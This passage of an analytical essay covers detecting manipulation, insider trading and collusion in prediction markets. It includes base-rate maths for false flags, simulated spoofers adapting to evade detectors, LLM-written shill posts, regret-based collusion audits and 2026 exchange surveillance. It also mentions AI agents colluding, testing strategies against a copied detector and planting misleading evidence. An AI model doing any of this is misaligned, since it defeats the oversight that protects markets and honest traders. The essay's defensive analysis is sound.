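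The score is also hard to calculate. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), Nechepurenko tried to calculate a version of it for 12,708 Polymarket markets and obtained scores for 88. Only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable when he slightly changed the assumed time of the news. Of 32 markets linked to documented cases of suspected insider trading, only one produced a score. In many of the others, the contract used an ambiguous term such as "strike" or "custody", so it was unclear exactly when the event had happened.

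People also disagree about whether exchanges should punish informed trading at all. Hong (2026), in *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*, reports Hanson's view that insiders should trade because the market exists to inform decisions. This argument is particularly strong inside an organisation. The company set up its migration market to get the rota agent's information, and a detector designed for stock exchanges might flag that agent because it is right so often.

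### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 0.1 per cent of one million trades are manipulative, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest trades. It would flag 950 manipulative trades and 9,990 honest ones.

| | Trades | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 1,000 | 950 |
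| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or 8.7 per cent. Catching every manipulative trade would raise that only to 9.1 per cent. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false alarms to about one in 1,000 honest trades.

A second check can greatly reduce false flags if it makes different mistakes from the first. If investigators apply another test with the same error rates but independent errors to the 10,940 flagged trades, about 902 manipulative trades and 100 honest ones remain flagged, so 90 per cent of the flags are correct. A second model trained on the same trading records would probably repeat many of the first one's errors, so an employment record or an access log is more useful as a second check.

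Investigators can also concentrate on markets where abuse is more common. If 1 per cent of trades in a market are manipulative, about 49 per cent of the original detector's flags are right. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) found that, across 41.6 million Kalshi trades, informed trading moved prices more in markets about a single name than in broader ones. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that long-shot bets won unusually often in military and defence markets, at 52 per cent of the time. These findings suggest where to look first, although they don't identify guilty traders.

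### Detectors against manipulators who adapt

The error rates in these examples are fixed, but a manipulator who knows about a detector will try to avoid it. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, simulated this contest for spoofing. They trained a neural network to tell a spoofer's orders from those of an honest market maker. A second network then modified the spoofer's orders to look more like the market maker's while staying close to the originals. The researchers ran the modified orders in the simulated market to see whether they still moved prices, added them to the detector's training data, and repeated the process twice more.

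| Spoofer | Caught by existing detector | Caught after retraining | Effect on price (original = 1) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100% | 1.00 | 411 |
| First adaptation | 0.59% | 100% | 0.50 | 362 |
| Second adaptation | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 310 |
| Third adaptation | 0% | 100% | 0.22 | 303 |

Each adaptation evaded the existing detector almost completely but also weakened the manipulation. A trader who made the same trades without spoofing earned 324, so spoofing added no profit after the second adaptation.

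This is encouraging for defenders, but in the simulation each new detector learned from labelled examples of the latest adaptation. A real exchange would first have to discover the new method, and the manipulator could profit until it did. Byrd's spoofing recognizer had a similar weakness.

Wang and Wellman's detector also had to recognise only one kind of honest trader. A real exchange has many kinds, so a detector there would have more chances to raise false alarms. They note that a cleverer adaptation might evade detection while keeping more of its effect.

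One alternative is to train a model on normal trading and flag departures from it, which doesn't require examples of every attack. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes an earlier detector of this kind for the Thai market. The detector compressed and reconstructed trading data and treated large reconstruction errors as a sign of manipulation. It did better than a rival neural network at finding pump-and-dump schemes. But an insider reacting to real news can also produce unusual trading.

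Language models have made it easier to disguise manipulative messages, and researchers have started testing detectors on such messages. In *Hide-and-Shill* (2025), a DeepSeek model wrote 1,000 manipulative posts that avoided the usual keywords. A new detector caught 892, while three other methods caught 412, 537 and 689. The test included no honest posts, so it gives no false-alarm rate, which the base-rate example shows is important. Unlike the spoofer in Wang and Wellman's study, the model that wrote the posts also doesn't appear to have practised evading the detector.

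*Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simulated exchange that checks on single transactions can miss conduct spread across several agents and over time.

### Auditing collusion through regret

Collusion is a good example of conduct that is visible only across many transactions. The forced-deviation audit looks for it by making a seller cut its price in a copy of the market. When no copy is available, an auditor can use past records to calculate each seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while its rivals did exactly what they did. For a contractor that bid b_t in week t against a rival's bid of r_t, the average regret over T weeks is

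R = max over b of (1/T) Σ [profit(b, r_t) − profit(b_t, r_t)].

When the two migration contractors, whose costs are $1,000, both always bid $2,000, each averages $500 a week. Either could have earned $999 by bidding a dollar less, so each has a regret of $499. If both bid $1,010, each earns $5 and could have earned $9 by bidding $1,009, so each has a regret of only $4. A contractor that competes hard should have little regret, because it takes the profitable opportunities its rival leaves. A stricter version of the test calculates regret separately for each price the contractor charged.

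High regret doesn't prove collusion. A contractor that always bids $2,000 out of habit also has a regret of $499, even if it would never punish a rival for undercutting it. The auditor has to check every seller's regret. If one contractor bids $1,999 every week against a rival that always bids $2,000, the lower bidder has almost no regret, although the company pays nearly twice the contractor's cost. The rival earns nothing and has a regret of $998.

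The result depends on costs too. If the contractors could persuade the auditor that each migration cost them $1,990, bids of $2,000 would look competitive. In ordinary retail markets, the auditor must also estimate how much a seller would have sold at prices it never charged.

Regret is harder to detect among colluding traders than among contractors. In the Kyle-style cartel that Tran and Yu describe, either of the two informed traders could raise its profit by only 12.5 per cent if it traded 50 per cent more while the other held back, whereas a contractor could almost double its profit by undercutting. An auditor would therefore need many more trades to distinguish the traders' missed profit from ordinary variation.

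### Surveillance in 2026

Kalshi checks users' identities before they can trade and reports all trades to the CFTC daily, according to Hong. In a notice republished in RecentlyHeard's *Kalshi Continues Crackdown On Political Insider Trading*, Kalshi said it had found that three political candidates had bet on races or markets involving them. It fined them between $539.85 and $6,229.30 and suspended each for five years. At least two of the bets were small, so a system that looked only for unusual trades, without checking who made them, might have missed them.

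Identifying a trader doesn't always reveal what information the trader has. Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026) quotes the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest, who says that companies can often identify who has access to their secrets, but that this is often very difficult for events on prediction markets. With AI agents, identity checks may establish who owns an account without showing what information the agent used. A company running its own market could log which files each agent opened before trading.

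Reuters reported in May that Kalshi had investigated and flagged more than 400 suspicious trades since the start of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. That is about 90 a month, up from fewer than 17 in 2025. Reuters' source said Polymarket was also flagging significantly more trades, but gave no numbers. Both exchanges had updated their rules to highlight bans on trading with confidential information or illegal tips, and Polymarket had removed some war-related contracts.

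Flags could have risen because abuse increased or because trading had grown quickly. Kalshi's annualised volume had more than tripled in six months, and Polymarket's monthly volume had risen from $3.8 billion to $10.3 billion in a year. If the share of suspicious trades stayed the same, flags would rise with volume. Kalshi may also have improved its detection or investigated more cases under political pressure. To separate these explanations, it could run the same detector on both years' trades and have investigators examine a random sample of the trades the detector had not flagged.

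The number of flagged trades is also a poor measure of the number of offences. Semafor's *Kalshi investigates insider trading, a first for prediction markets* reports that, according to Kalshi's head of enforcement, investigators clear the vast majority of flagged trades. People online suspected that a Pentagon employee had placed one large bet on strikes against Iran, but the head of enforcement said it came from a confident trader who turned out to be wrong.

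Regulators are still working out their role in prediction markets. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that event contracts on CFTC-regulated exchanges fall under the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on derivatives. The CFTC began drafting rules for prediction markets in March 2026, while disputing with individual states over who should regulate them. Stephanie (2026) reported on 30 October, in *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*, that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, was monitoring prediction markets for insider trading and fraud. Contracts on company earnings had raised new questions about which federal agency was responsible.

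Small bets also attract attention. ABC 10 News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Kalshi was examining a handful of such bets.

### Which advantages grow with capability

More capable AI could help defenders most with investigation. If each of the 10,940 flags in the base-rate example took a person an hour to review, the work would occupy five or six full-time employees for a year. An AI investigator could check news reports, company records and trading histories at much lower cost. It could also examine cases that an exchange would otherwise ignore because the sums are small. However, it would also need a low false-alarm rate, and a manipulator could plant misleading evidence.

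Attackers can use the same capability to test many strategies against a copy of the detector, if they can obtain one. They have an advantage until the exchange discovers a new attack method and retrains its model. Wang and Wellman's results suggest that hiding an attack also makes it less effective, but we don't know whether this would hold for an attacker far more capable than their network.

Some of the defenders' advantages depend on authority more than capability. An exchange can demand identification, see cancelled orders and hold back payments. Delaying payment gives investigators time to act, but it also ties up honest traders' money, which could leave less for correcting prices.

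Withholding payment may not be enough to deter an attack. Suppose an agent can force a "yes" result and buys contracts at 30 cents each. It gains 70 cents per contract if it escapes detection and loses 30 cents if the exchange confiscates everything. The attack therefore pays unless the exchange catches it more than 70 per cent of the time. If the exchange catches only 10 per cent of such attacks, it would need to add a fine of more than $6 per contract, which it can collect only if it can identify the agent's owner and the owner has the money. Confiscating market winnings also does little to deter a manipulator whose reward comes from outside the market.

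Time can also favour the defender, because an attacker has to evade both the detectors in use when it trades and any better ones that investigators later run on the same records. In a market with verified owners, an attack that succeeds today could still lead to a penalty years later. If the attacker used an anonymous wallet and has already withdrawn the money, investigators with a better detector may establish what happened but have no way to punish the attacker.
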